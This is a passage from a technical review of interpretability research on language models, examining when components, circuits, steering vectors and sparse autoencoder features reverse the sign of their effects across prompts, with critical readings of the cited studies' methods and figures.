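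A shared cause seems more likely than 45 components independently reversing their roles on the letter B. Lieberum and colleagues had no explanation for the B result, but suspected that backup behaviour elsewhere in the model distorts the effect of patching one component. They also found that inserting all 45 outputs together recovered almost all of the model's performance, which doesn't fit well with most of the components being harmful on a quarter of the answers.

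Mixing activations from two prompts might also make Chinchilla less likely to answer B, whichever component the experimenter patches. Every component would then appear harmful on B questions. Inserting activations from a different question with the same right answer would test this. The output measure also changes from prompt to prompt because it follows the correct letter, so the result doesn't establish that any component's effect on one particular letter changed sign.

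Both studies are now old, and neither gives the share of components that reverse. Later researchers have mostly turned to splitting a component's effect into smaller parts or comparing whole circuits.

### Cancellation between token positions

Effects can also cancel within a single prompt. Methods for finding circuits often score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They usually add up each edge's scores over all token positions. If an edge scores +3 at "Mary" and −2.8 at the second "John", its total is only +0.2.

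Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tested how much this matters for GPT-2 small on the name task. They ranked the edges by two different totals. For the first, they summed the absolute scores over positions and prompts. For the second, they summed the signed scores over positions within each prompt, then summed the absolute values of the results over prompts. An edge's two totals can differ only if it has both positive and negative scores within a prompt.

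| Edges compared | Difference between the two rankings | Difference between repeats of one ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

The last column is a control, in which Haklay and colleagues applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data. Cancellation clearly affects which edges look most important, but these percentages don't measure how many edges have mixed signs. An edge could have mixed signs and keep its rank, or lose its place only because another edge moved up. The scores are also gradient estimates, which can match measured effects poorly.

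Haklay and colleagues then built a method that scores each edge separately at each position. On a task about completing ranges of years, such as a war that lasted from 1741 to some later year, its circuits matched the full model about as well as ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude more edges. Avoiding cancellation accounts for only part of this improvement, because the new method can also leave out an edge at positions where it does nothing, while the old one has to include it at every position or none.

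### Cancellation between pathways

A component's effect at one position can still be a sum of opposing parts, because its output reaches the answer along many routes. Kramár and colleagues saw this in language models when they looked for components that gradients had badly underestimated. They highlighted three. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so later layers must have cancelled most of what these components wrote. (The third had no direct effect.)

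Kramár and colleagues reduce such errors by repeating the estimate, each time blocking the gradient through a different later layer, and then averaging the absolute values of the results. If two routes cancel, blocking a layer that only one of them uses reveals the effect of the other.

Liu and colleagues measured cancellation between paths in much more detail in 2026, though in image classifiers and a model of the retina. One of their networks recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. A neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of the digit 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3". This neuron connects to that score by 16,384 paths through the other two hidden layers. Some paths raised the score and others lowered it, by nearly equal total amounts.

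To see how typical this was, Liu and colleagues divided the total size of each first-layer neuron's contributions by its net contribution. This number was roughly three times as large when they counted full paths as when they counted only edges to the next layer. Three networks trained from different random seeds gave nearly the same result. If a neuron's number rose from 2 to 6, its cancellation ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.83.

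Some increase in cancellation was guaranteed, because adding several paths into one edge can hide opposite signs but can't create them. A finer division therefore never shows less cancellation, and only the size of the increase is an empirical finding. The same argument applies to splitting effects by position or by prompt, so cancellation ratios from studies with different units aren't directly comparable.

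The retina model is better evidence of effect reversal than opposing paths are. Opposing paths show that a component's net effect is what remains after larger effects partly cancel, but the net effect could still have the same sign on every input. The model predicts how strongly a cell in a mouse's eye fires during a film, and it has 256 paths between cell types. Some of these paths changed sign during the film, while others always raised or always lowered the predicted firing rate. The output measure stayed the same, so the paths that changed sign are examples of effect reversal, at least in a small network.

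Liu and colleagues also report that, in an image-classifying transformer, patterns of contributions from pairs of attention heads changed sign between images of the same class, such as pill bottles. This evidence is weaker because they appear to measure the patterns relative to the average image. If so, some images must fall on each side of zero even if no pair of heads reverses.

As with ablation, the choice of baseline can change a contribution's sign. The digit network's contributions describe how the output changes between a baseline image and the real one. When Liu and colleagues replaced their black baseline with a grey one or an average digit, nearly all of the paths through the chosen neuron kept their sign on most images, but nearly all of them flipped on a few. On those few, the neuron's activation on the real image was between its activations on the two baselines, so it increased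 from one baseline and decreased from the other.

### Does a task have one circuit?

Most work in 2026 on variation between prompts has instead examined whether a model uses the same circuit for every version of a task. If it doesn't, a component's role might well change from one version to the next. The results so far seem to conflict.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt, starting from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head involved, they looked for the earlier components that made it attend where it did, by removing their contributions from the calculation until the attention fell below a threshold. They then repeated this for the heads they found.

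The prompts for the name task varied in both the order of the names and the wording. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. Pythia-160M's circuits fell into more and smaller groups, depending on the wording.

The two groups in GPT-2 small share an important head, 9.9, which copies the right name to the output, but they differ in the information that determines where this head attends. In the standard sentence about John and Mary, the right name is the second in the opening pair. On prompts like this, four heads mark that name with a signal that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 then attends to it. When the right name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

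Franco and colleagues report a negative similarity between the signals that head 9.9 receives in the two groups of prompts. This describes the head's input and doesn't show that its role reverses, since the head copies the name it attends to in both groups. The researchers also traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, which leaves out many of the cases in which a usually helpful head might have done harm.

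The multilingual model mGPT reused many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the same task, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found even larger differences. They collected 1,000 prompts from several templates that test whether a verb agrees with its subject, as in "The book on the table", and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups that had almost no circuit edges in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the name and year tasks.

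Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in an unlimited number of ways. They warn that an intervention based on known templates might not work on a new one. They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping this would force the models to use one circuit for all templates. The circuits for different templates did overlap more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the overlap was not clear evidence that the templates shared a single circuit.

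### Different circuits that do the same thing

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits can look different without working differently. In their main task, a model copies from a repeated sequence of unrelated words, so after A B C D … A B C it should predict D. They kept this structure fixed and changed only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with three repeats of each condition.

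Circuits for different frequency bands differed. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. This difference is statistically reliable but small, and most of the variation came from the search itself. Only 21–27% of this model's edges appeared in all three repeats of the search for the same band.

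Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered:

- **Shared edges.** In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.
- **Band-specific edges.** Edges found for only one band couldn't do the task alone. When added to the edges common to all conditions, they helped on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on their own.
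- **Repeats.** Circuits from different repeats worked about equally well on each other's test data, despite the low overlap.
- **Well-known heads.** In the largest model, all 25 heads with the classic attention pattern for copying were part of the core common to all conditions.

These tests can detect a real difference in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, and the circuit comparison also detected the difference.

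One of their checks also reversed the sign of an effect. In the smallest Pythia model, adding the band-specific edges raised accuracy on their own band by 12.2 percentage points when activations from altered prompts filled the remaining gaps, and by 11.5 points when mean values did. With zeros in the gaps, adding the same edges lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, so they would have seemed harmful in a study that used only zeros.

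### How the results fit together

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the sentence structure fixed and varied word frequency, while Franco and colleagues and Wu and colleagues varied the order of names or the template. A model could easily use the same mechanism for rare and common words but different mechanisms for different sentence structures. Results on subject–verb agreement fit this explanation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on that task with a fixed six-token structure, the circuits again differed but worked across frequency bands. On the same task, Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between the circuits for some templates.

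Random variation in the search is unlikely to explain such an extreme result, because Wu and colleagues found that circuits within a template were usually very similar. But low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Researchers would need to test that by running each template's circuit on the other templates, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for frequency bands. If the circuits still worked, the model would probably have several interchangeable routes to the same answer.

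The size of the unit also matters, because a circuit made of whole heads can stay the same while the signals between those heads change, as happened with head 9.9. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the shared core's accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept all the outgoing connections of every selected component instead of only the selected edges. Scoring whole components this way can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

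A large difference in a circuit's measured performance between prompts may mean little, because researchers often divide the circuit's behaviour by the full model's, and this fraction can become very large when the full model barely responds to the prompt. For one sentence, Wu and colleagues found an error of 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and around 80 with a larger circuit. They attribute such extreme values mainly to division by a number close to zero.

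### A changed circuit is not a changed sign

Whichever side is right about circuits, the dispute says little about reversals. Suppose a search keeps any component whose effect has a size of at least 0.3:

| Component | Effect on prompt 1 | Effect on prompt 2 | In the circuit for | Change of sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | +0.35 | +0.25 | Prompt 1 only | No |
| Y | +0.80 | −0.80 | Both prompts | Yes |

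Comparing the two circuits would suggest that X changed its role and Y didn't, which is the wrong way round.

Pooling the prompts makes this worse, because X has an average effect of +0.30 and stays in the circuit, while Y averages zero and drops out. Wu and colleagues describe the usual procedure as averaging the signed scores over prompts, then keeping the edges with the largest absolute averages. Kramár and colleagues avoided this order of steps in their estimates. Circuits found by the usual procedure will tend to leave out the components that reverse most evenly, so a survey of such circuits would make reversals look rarer than they are.

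The studies in this section handled sign as follows:

| Study | What varied | What it recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kramár and colleagues | Names in one template | Signed effects for each pair of prompts, summarised as a ratio |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Questions and their right letters | Signed effects for each prompt |
| Haklay and colleagues | Token positions | Signed estimates, compared only through rankings |
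| Liu and colleagues | Paths and inputs | Signed contributions, but not in language models |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording and language | Circuit membership and the signals between components |
| Wu and colleagues | Templates | Circuit membership, based on the size of scores |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Circuit membership, and the effect of groups of edges on accuracy |

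None of these studies reports what share of a language model's components reverse roles between identifiable kinds of prompt. The studies that kept the sign of each effect show that mixed effects are common, but they don't show how often any property of the prompt predicts the sign. The 2026 circuit studies compared clearly defined kinds of prompt but didn't report the sign of each component's effect on each kind.

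Wu and colleagues describe one case in which an intervention's effect reversed. They used one sentence to find a circuit that could encourage plural verbs. When they patched this circuit into the model's run on another sentence, the model favoured singular verbs.

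## Steering vectors that work backwards

Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely, whereas most of the experiments so far removed a component. The added vector is the same for every input, so only the later layers or the output measure can change the sign of its effect, as with an SAE feature.

### Building and applying a steering vector

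The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, needs pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a question about short-sightedness. The model can have 100 dollars after a week (option A) or 10 dollars right now (option B). One copy of the prompt ends with the short-sighted answer, B, and the other ends with A. The experimenter records the residual stream at the answer letter in both copies, subtracts one from the other, and averages over many questions:

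steering vector *s* = average of (activation with the behaviour's answer − activation with the opposite answer)

Whatever the two copies share cancels in the subtraction. Averaging should then remove most of what is peculiar to a single question.

To steer the model, the experimenter adds λ·*s* to the stream at the same layer, where the multiplier λ sets the strength. A negative λ is supposed to suppress the behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, the output measure is the lead of the behaviour's answer over the other one. The effect of steering is this lead with the vector added minus the lead without it. For small λ, the gradient formula from earlier gives

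effect on input *x* ≈ λ · (*s* · *g*(*x*))

where *g*(*x*) is the gradient of the output measure on that input. The recipe for *s* uses only activations and never looks at *g*, so nothing in it guarantees a positive effect.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to report how steering effects vary from one input to the next, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They used 40 datasets, most of which consisted of model-written questions about traits such as power-seeking, religious belief and willingness to accept new goals. They built a vector for each dataset from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%, in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

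They steered each test question with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the resulting leads. The slope of this line is the question's steerability, and a question with a negative slope is anti-steerable. Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable.

In some datasets, such as the one on short-sightedness, the slopes formed two separate clusters instead of one broad spread. This suggests some property of the question determines the slope's sign.

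One such property is the answer format. Tan and colleagues found that a vector often worked better when the answer showing the behaviour had a particular letter. For example, steering worked better when that answer was B for willingness to accept a neutral new goal, and when it was A on a dataset about the model's self-awareness. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", vectors usually worked better towards "Yes".

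Here is how a letter could reverse the effect, with made-up numbers. Suppose a vector raises the behaviour's answer by 0.5 relative to the other answer, but also raises B by 1 relative to A:

| Behaviour's answer | Effect on the behaviour's lead | Effect on B's lead over A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.5 + 1 = +1.5 | +1.5 |
| A | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | +0.5 |

If the two cases are equally common, half the questions are anti-steerable even though the average effect is +0.5. But the vector favours B every time, so this is a value reversal.

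Unlike this bias, a model's ordinary preference for one letter is there with or without steering, so subtracting the two leads cancels it. For the same reason, recalibrating the model's logits wouldn't fix the problem.

Balancing the training data didn't remove the bias either. Tan and colleagues built the vectors from data in which each letter marked the answer showing the behaviour equally often. If the letters contributed the same difference to every pair, their effects would cancel in the average, so the bias must have a more complex source, such as letters that interact with the question or later layers that respond unevenly to the vector. The team didn't identify the source.

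The answer format explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. The unexplained variation could include genuine effect reversals, other biases or noise.

The datasets that were hard to steer in Llama were mostly hard to steer in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77). They also mostly stayed hard when Tan and colleagues changed the prompt, for instance by telling the model that it was or wasn't being watched (the correlation between steerability under the original prompt and under the changed prompts was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen).

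### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked whether better training prompts would help. They built vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 36 of these datasets, using seven types of prompt. Some prompts told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, some included five solved examples, and some ended with the answer already filled in. They trained each vector on 250 questions and tested it on 500 others with λ = 1.

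All seven types of steering vector had a positive effect on average, but had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of the test questions. No type was clearly best. In individual datasets, the share of questions with a reversed effect ranged from 3% to 50%.

A rate near 50%, at the high end of this range, may only mean that the vector is unrelated to the behaviour, since such a vector would be expected to move about half of the questions the wrong way. The six most steerable datasets are more informative. Their average effect was a substantial 2.1 to 3.2 logits, but the vectors still moved 9.5% to 22.5% of questions the wrong way, depending on the prompt type.

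Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would be reliable. The first is how well the individual differences agree:

agreement = average cosine similarity between each training pair's difference and *s*

A cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as *s* in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with *s* would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable.

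The second property is how well *s* separates the two classes of activations. Braun projected every training activation onto the line through the two class averages and calculated

*d′* = distance between the two averages / typical spread within a class

If the averages are at −1 and +1 and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, *d′* is 4 and the classes barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, *d′* is 1 and they overlap heavily. In both cases, steering with λ = 1 moves the average negative example onto the average positive one. But in the second case, it is much harder to tell an example's class from its position on the line.

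Higher agreement and higher *d′* were both associated with larger average effects and fewer reversed questions. Braun concludes that answer-letter bias is one case of a wider problem, in which a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model. Braun acknowledges that some other factor could underlie both measures.

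In a further check, Braun found that a trained classifier could find a direction that fully separated the two classes, even in a dataset that was hard to steer. This check is weaker than it looks because Braun trained the classifier on 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and then projected the same activations onto that direction. With more dimensions than examples, some direction will almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random.

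Anti-steerability also depends on the vector, so a question that one vector moves the wrong way may respond normally to another vector for the same behaviour. Vectors built from different prompt types mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, but their effects on individual questions were much less similar. The effects of the vector built from solved examples were even negatively correlated with those of many of the others.

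### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

The vectors above fail on some inputs and succeed on others. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes vectors that detect a concept well but steer backwards on average over all inputs. Most of these "inverted steering vectors" come from individual attention heads. They are made and used in the same way as other steering vectors, except that the experimenter averages differences in one head's output and adds the resulting vector to that output.

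An inverted vector has to meet three criteria:

1. **Discrimination.** The vector must separate texts that show the concept from texts that don't. Torop and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher along the vector than a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance.
2. **Effect size.** They take the highest average concept score reached by subtracting the vector, and deduct the lowest reached by adding it. The difference must be large and positive, whereas a normal vector would lower the score when subtracted and raise it when added.
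3. **Monotonicity.** The rank correlation between steering strength and concept score must be strongly negative, so that adding more of the vector steadily reduces the concept.

The second and third criteria apply only to strengths at which the model still gives usable answers. One head in Qwen 2.5 14B detects wealth-seeking answers with an AUC of 0.97. Its effect size in the inverted direction is 0.5, and its monotonicity is −1, the lowest possible value.

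Torop and colleagues looked for inverted steering vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They tested five concepts in each model, for 15 model-concept pairs: willingness to accept new goals, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. For each pair, they steered every head that detected the concept well, generally with an AUC of at least 0.85, and kept the three strongest vectors of each kind, inverted and regular. They chose these 45 inverted and 45 regular vectors using one set of questions and measured them again on another.

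These equal numbers come from the design and don't show how common inversion is. For that, Torop and colleagues counted all the strong cases in Gemma, combining the five concepts:

| Place steered | Candidates | Strongly inverted | Strongly regular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 | 95 |
| Whole layers | 91 | 4 | 13 |

"Strongly" here means an effect size of at least 0.1 and a monotonicity of at least 0.8 in either direction. By this standard, inverted heads were nearly as common as regular ones. Whole layers were rarely inverted, and their strongest inverted effect was 0.25, while eight regular effects reached 0.5.

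The formula for the effect allows inversion because detection and control depend on different things. Detection depends on whether activations line up with *s* when the concept is present, while control depends on *s* · *g*. For example, a head could respond to a concept by suppressing it, much as copy suppression heads respond to a predicted word by lowering its logit. The head's output would then indicate that the concept is present, but adding more of that output would suppress the concept. Torop and colleagues don't establish that the inverted heads work this way.

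Other recent work also finds that the directions that detect a concept can differ from those that control it, though mostly without a change of sign. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that detected a concept best was never the one that steered it best in the models tested. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separated fake from real cases perfectly, but the direction that changed the model's behaviour separated them with an AUC of about 0.7.

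Looking at the model's output seems to help predict how well steering will work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the final readout to intermediate layers and checked how often it already gave the right token. Across 24 families of simple concepts, the best layer's accuracy correlated with the strength of steering's effect, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

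### A test that uses later heads

Finding inverted vectors by generating and grading text is expensive. Torop and colleagues developed a cheaper test, which checks how steering one head affects later heads that also detect the concept:

1. Add the vector to the head at some strength α, and run the model on a set of questions without generating an answer.
2. In each later head that detects the concept well, measure how far the output moved along that head's own concept vector.
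3. Divide the average movement by how much this quantity normally varies between questions.
4. Repeat for several values of α, and fit a straight line to the results.
5. Average the slopes over all the later heads to get the "spoof score".

Suppose that a later head's position along its concept vector normally has a standard deviation of 2. If adding the first head's vector at α = 5 lowers that position by 2 on average, the response is −1 standard deviation. If α = −5 gives +1, the slope is −0.2 per unit of α. A positive α therefore makes the first head look as if the concept is present and the later head look as if it's absent.

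The spoof score was usually negative for inverted vectors and positive for regular ones. Its AUC for separating the two groups was 0.91 across all 90 vectors and 0.99 among the 36 with the strongest and steadiest effects. Its sign alone classified 82% of the 90 correctly. Torop and colleagues estimate that the test takes 2.6 GPU-hours for 128 heads in Gemma, compared with 127 for generating text at every strength.

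They present the score as a diagnostic, not an explanation of inversion. It shows that the reversal begins inside the model before the model writes an answer, but not which computation causes it.

### What a sign flip can repair

Inverted vectors are a problem for Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a well-known steering method. ITI steers the heads that best detect a concept and uses the same sign for all of them, so inverted heads work against the rest. Torop and colleagues kept the method but flipped the sign for every head with a negative spoof score. They then tried to promote and to suppress each concept in all 15 pairs, and had another language model grade the answers.

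Flipping gave better results than ordinary ITI in 27 of the 30 experiments, with improvements of 0.9% to 138%. All three exceptions were in Qwen. In one, where the goal was to suppress refusal, the average score was 2.66 without steering, 2.21 with ordinary ITI and 2.72 with the flips, so the flipped intervention was slightly worse than no steering. The test misclassifies about one vector in five, so some wrong flips are to be expected.

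An experiment on refusal in Gemma shows why flipping usually helps. Scores run from 1 to 4:

| Method | Promoting refusal | Suppressing refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| ITI | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| ITI without the inverted heads | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| ITI with the inverted heads flipped | 3.18 | 2.15 |

Ordinary ITI had almost no effect in either direction. Leaving out the inverted heads made it work, and flipping them made it work better. So the heads could influence the behaviour, but their effects had largely cancelled out.

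Flipping a steering vector's sign would not solve the problem of anti-steerable inputs. If a vector moves 30% of inputs the wrong way, the flipped vector will move roughly the other 70% the wrong way. If it moves 50% the wrong way, flipping leaves that share roughly unchanged. Anti-steerable inputs need a different vector or a correction that depends on the input.

An inverted vector isn't a reversal of either kind, because its average effect has the same sign throughout. That sign is just the opposite of what the vector's success at detection suggested. However, Torop and colleagues define inversion by averages over questions and don't report how many individual questions follow the average. Flipping an inverted vector's sign could therefore do harm on a minority of questions.

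### Are the reversals artefacts?

Two objections to the evidence from anti-steerable inputs have some merit. The first is that a badly made vector will misbehave, and the second is that forcing a model to answer with a letter creates effects that wouldn't appear in ordinary text.

The link between reversals and low agreement supports the first. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for it in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They looked for "sharp" directions, along which a small change to the steering vector changes the output abruptly. These directions accounted for only 1–5% of a typical vector's squared length, but steering with that part alone gave reversal rates of 53% to 100% in 36 combinations of model, task and layer. Removing that part gave better results than the standard vector in all 25 of their tests on generated text.

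This doesn't show that cleaning a vector would prevent reversals on anti-steerable inputs. Azizi and colleagues say that removing the sharp part barely changes next-token measurements, where Tan and Braun found the reversals. Their reversal rate is also hard to interpret. They count an input as reversed if the steered model gives the target token a lower probability than the opposite token. Unless they also subtracted the unsteered difference, this would include inputs on which the model already preferred the opposite token before steering.

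Azizi and colleagues also report that the standard vector had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks. This seems to conflict with the rarity of inverted layers in Gemma, possibly because Azizi and colleagues built each vector from only 20 pairs. In Braun's datasets, it generally took about 150 pairs to build a vector whose cosine similarity with one built from 500 pairs was above 0.95.

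The evidence is against the simplest versions of the poor-vector objection. Braun and colleagues used 250 pairs, so too little data is unlikely to be the main problem. None of their seven prompt types removed the reversals. Tan and colleagues repeated their search for the best layer on the datasets that were hardest to steer, and almost always got the same layer. Changing the range of multipliers didn't alter the overall pattern.

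More strength isn't a clean solution. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A multiplier of 8 almost always shifted the logits, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. (That paper calls the resistant prompts "anti-steerable", although it describes them as failing to move and not as moving backwards.)

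The multiple-choice objection is harder to dismiss. Tan and Braun measured reversals only on forced choices, and some of the reversals are plainly due to the answer format. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which multiple-choice results generally matched written answers, but results can match on average even if individual reversals don't. In ordinary generated text, the share of inputs on which steering's effect reverses could be as high as 29–43% or much lower.

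Neither objection weakens the evidence for inverted vectors much. These vectors detect their concepts well by design, so they don't have the poor separation that predicts anti-steerability. This also makes *d′* less useful to an engineer, because good separation went with reliable steering in Braun's whole-layer vectors, but in single heads it doesn't even guarantee steering in the right direction.

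Torop and colleagues found their 45 inverted vectors with multiple-choice questions, but they also confirmed four examples on written answers, and the 27 improvements from flipping signs were all on written answers. They also tried an intervention that rescales activations as well as shifting them. Reversing it for the heads with negative spoof scores improved the results in both directions for all three pairs of model and concept they tested.

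## Sparse autoencoder features tested across contexts

Researchers built sparse autoencoders to split a model's activations into features with one meaning each. Even a feature with one meaning can affect the output differently on different texts, because later layers can respond differently to it even though it always writes in the same direction.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for thousands of features in Gemma-2-2B. They compared three SAEs of the residual stream after layer 12, about halfway through the model, each with about 65,000 features. The SAEs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Training penalises the ReLU version for using many features, while TopK keeps only the most active few at each token. Matryoshka Batch TopK applies its limit to a whole batch of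 tokens and learns smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

### Measuring the shape of a feature's effects

For each text on which a feature is active, Hoang and colleagues ran the model twice. In the first run, they replaced the residual stream at one token with the SAE's reconstruction of it. In the second, they used the same reconstruction without the feature. Subtracting one set of logits from the other gives a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary, showing which tokens the feature's removal favoured. Repeating this on up to 64 texts gives a cloud of such lists. (They subtract in the order removed minus intact, which turns the whole cloud around but doesn't change its shape.)

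They then rescaled every list to the same length and compared directions. If removing a feature always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions, the cosine similarity between any two lists is 1. If removing it has exactly the opposite effect on some texts, the similarity between those texts' lists and the rest is −1. An automatic procedure uses these similarities to sort the clouds by shape. For variation in size alone, the procedure only adds a flag to the feature, and Hoang and colleagues don't report how many features it flagged.

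The researchers expected the shape to depend on what a feature is for, so they collected two kinds of features. Value-like features are tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in. To find them, the researchers used pairs of prompts like "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and the same sentence about Tokyo. They then searched for features that could carry the country from the second prompt to the first, so that the model answers "Japan", without changing other facts about Paris such as its language. This gave 19,382 features across the three SAEs, of which 10,632 had a measurable effect on at least eight texts.

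Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. Hoang and colleagues looked for them in four tasks:

- copying the word that followed an earlier appearance of a random sequence
- labelling a list of words by the trigger words in it
- completing rules about made-up categories, such as "Every storpist is a"
- translating a word after seeing some examples, which also requires stored knowledge

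A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and, in at least 90% of the prompt families, on at least 90% of the questions. Only 239 features qualified, counted separately for each task and SAE. None was also a value-like feature.

Adding up the results for the three SAEs gives these totals:

| Shape of the cloud | Value-like | Pointer-like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
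| One line, with texts on both sides (a sign flip) | 14 (0.1%) | 0 |
| One line, but fits neither label above | 8 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Several separate directions | 12 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Variation within a few dimensions | 2,024 (19.0%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| No defined shape | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

### How rare sign flips are

Only 14 features in the study had effects that reversed along a single line. Twelve came from the ReLU SAE, two from Matryoshka Batch TopK and none from TopK.

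Features with one steady direction were nearly as rare, though. Only 50 features had effects close to a single line, and 14 of those flipped sign. In the ReLU SAE, 12 features flipped and 5 kept a steady direction. Flips were therefore not so unusual among the few features simple enough to show one clearly.

The cut-offs also let some reversals through. A cloud counts as one direction if the average similarity between its lists is at least 0.8. If all the lists lie exactly on one line and a fraction *b* of them point the minority way, then

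average similarity ≈ (1 − 2*b*)²

With *b* = 0.05 this is 0.81, so a feature that reverses completely on one text in twenty still counts as steady. A feature counts as a sign flip only if its less common sign appears in at least 15% of the texts.

A bigger problem is that the flip label describes the whole output, while an effect reversal concerns one chosen output measure. Suppose removing a feature changes the logits of "France", "Japan" and "Spain" by +1, +2 and 0 on one text, and by −1, 0 and +2 on another. The effect on "France" has reversed, but the cosine similarity between the two lists is only −0.2. They are closer to perpendicular than to opposite, so a cloud full of such lists would look diffuse. If the directions in a cloud were unrelated, the effect on any fixed logit difference would be positive on about half the texts. The 99.9% of features without the flip label could therefore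 include many effect reversals.

The 14 flips may also overstate the change in behaviour. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, but Hoang and colleagues left such shifts in their comparison. A feature whose removal raises nearly all logits on some texts and lowers them on others would count as a flip, even if the model's choice of token barely changed.

### Scattered effects can still be helpful

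Most of the pointer-like clouds were diffuse or had no defined shape, but this doesn't mean the features are unreliable. A feature that helps the model copy has to raise "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, so its effects would point in different directions even if it supported the right answer every time.

A feature with a steady effect on the right answer can seem to have no consistent effect when the experimenter looks at particular tokens, which is the opposite of the confusion over value reversal.

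Hoang and colleagues have evidence that the pointer-like features help as a group. They removed each task's features together, then did the same with equally large sets of similarly active features for comparison. Removing the pointer-like features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points, and always by more than removing the comparison sets. On the word-labelling task, for example, removing nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the comparison sets left it at 93.6%.

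Accuracy started at 100% because the test included only prompts that the intact model answered correctly. Removing features could therefore only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, so a set that helps on these prompts but causes mistakes on others would look purely helpful. Removing whole sets also doesn't show whether each feature in a set helps.

The value-like result is more surprising, since one might expect a feature tied to a fixed fact to favour the same tokens everywhere. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature could favour other countries on one prompt and change the language or grammar on another. They give strong evidence that a single fixed direction poorly summarises most features' effects, at least at this layer of this model.

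### What a label leaves out

Researchers usually label a feature by having a second language model read texts that strongly activate the feature and write a short description. This label describes when the feature fires, but people often take it to describe what the feature does.

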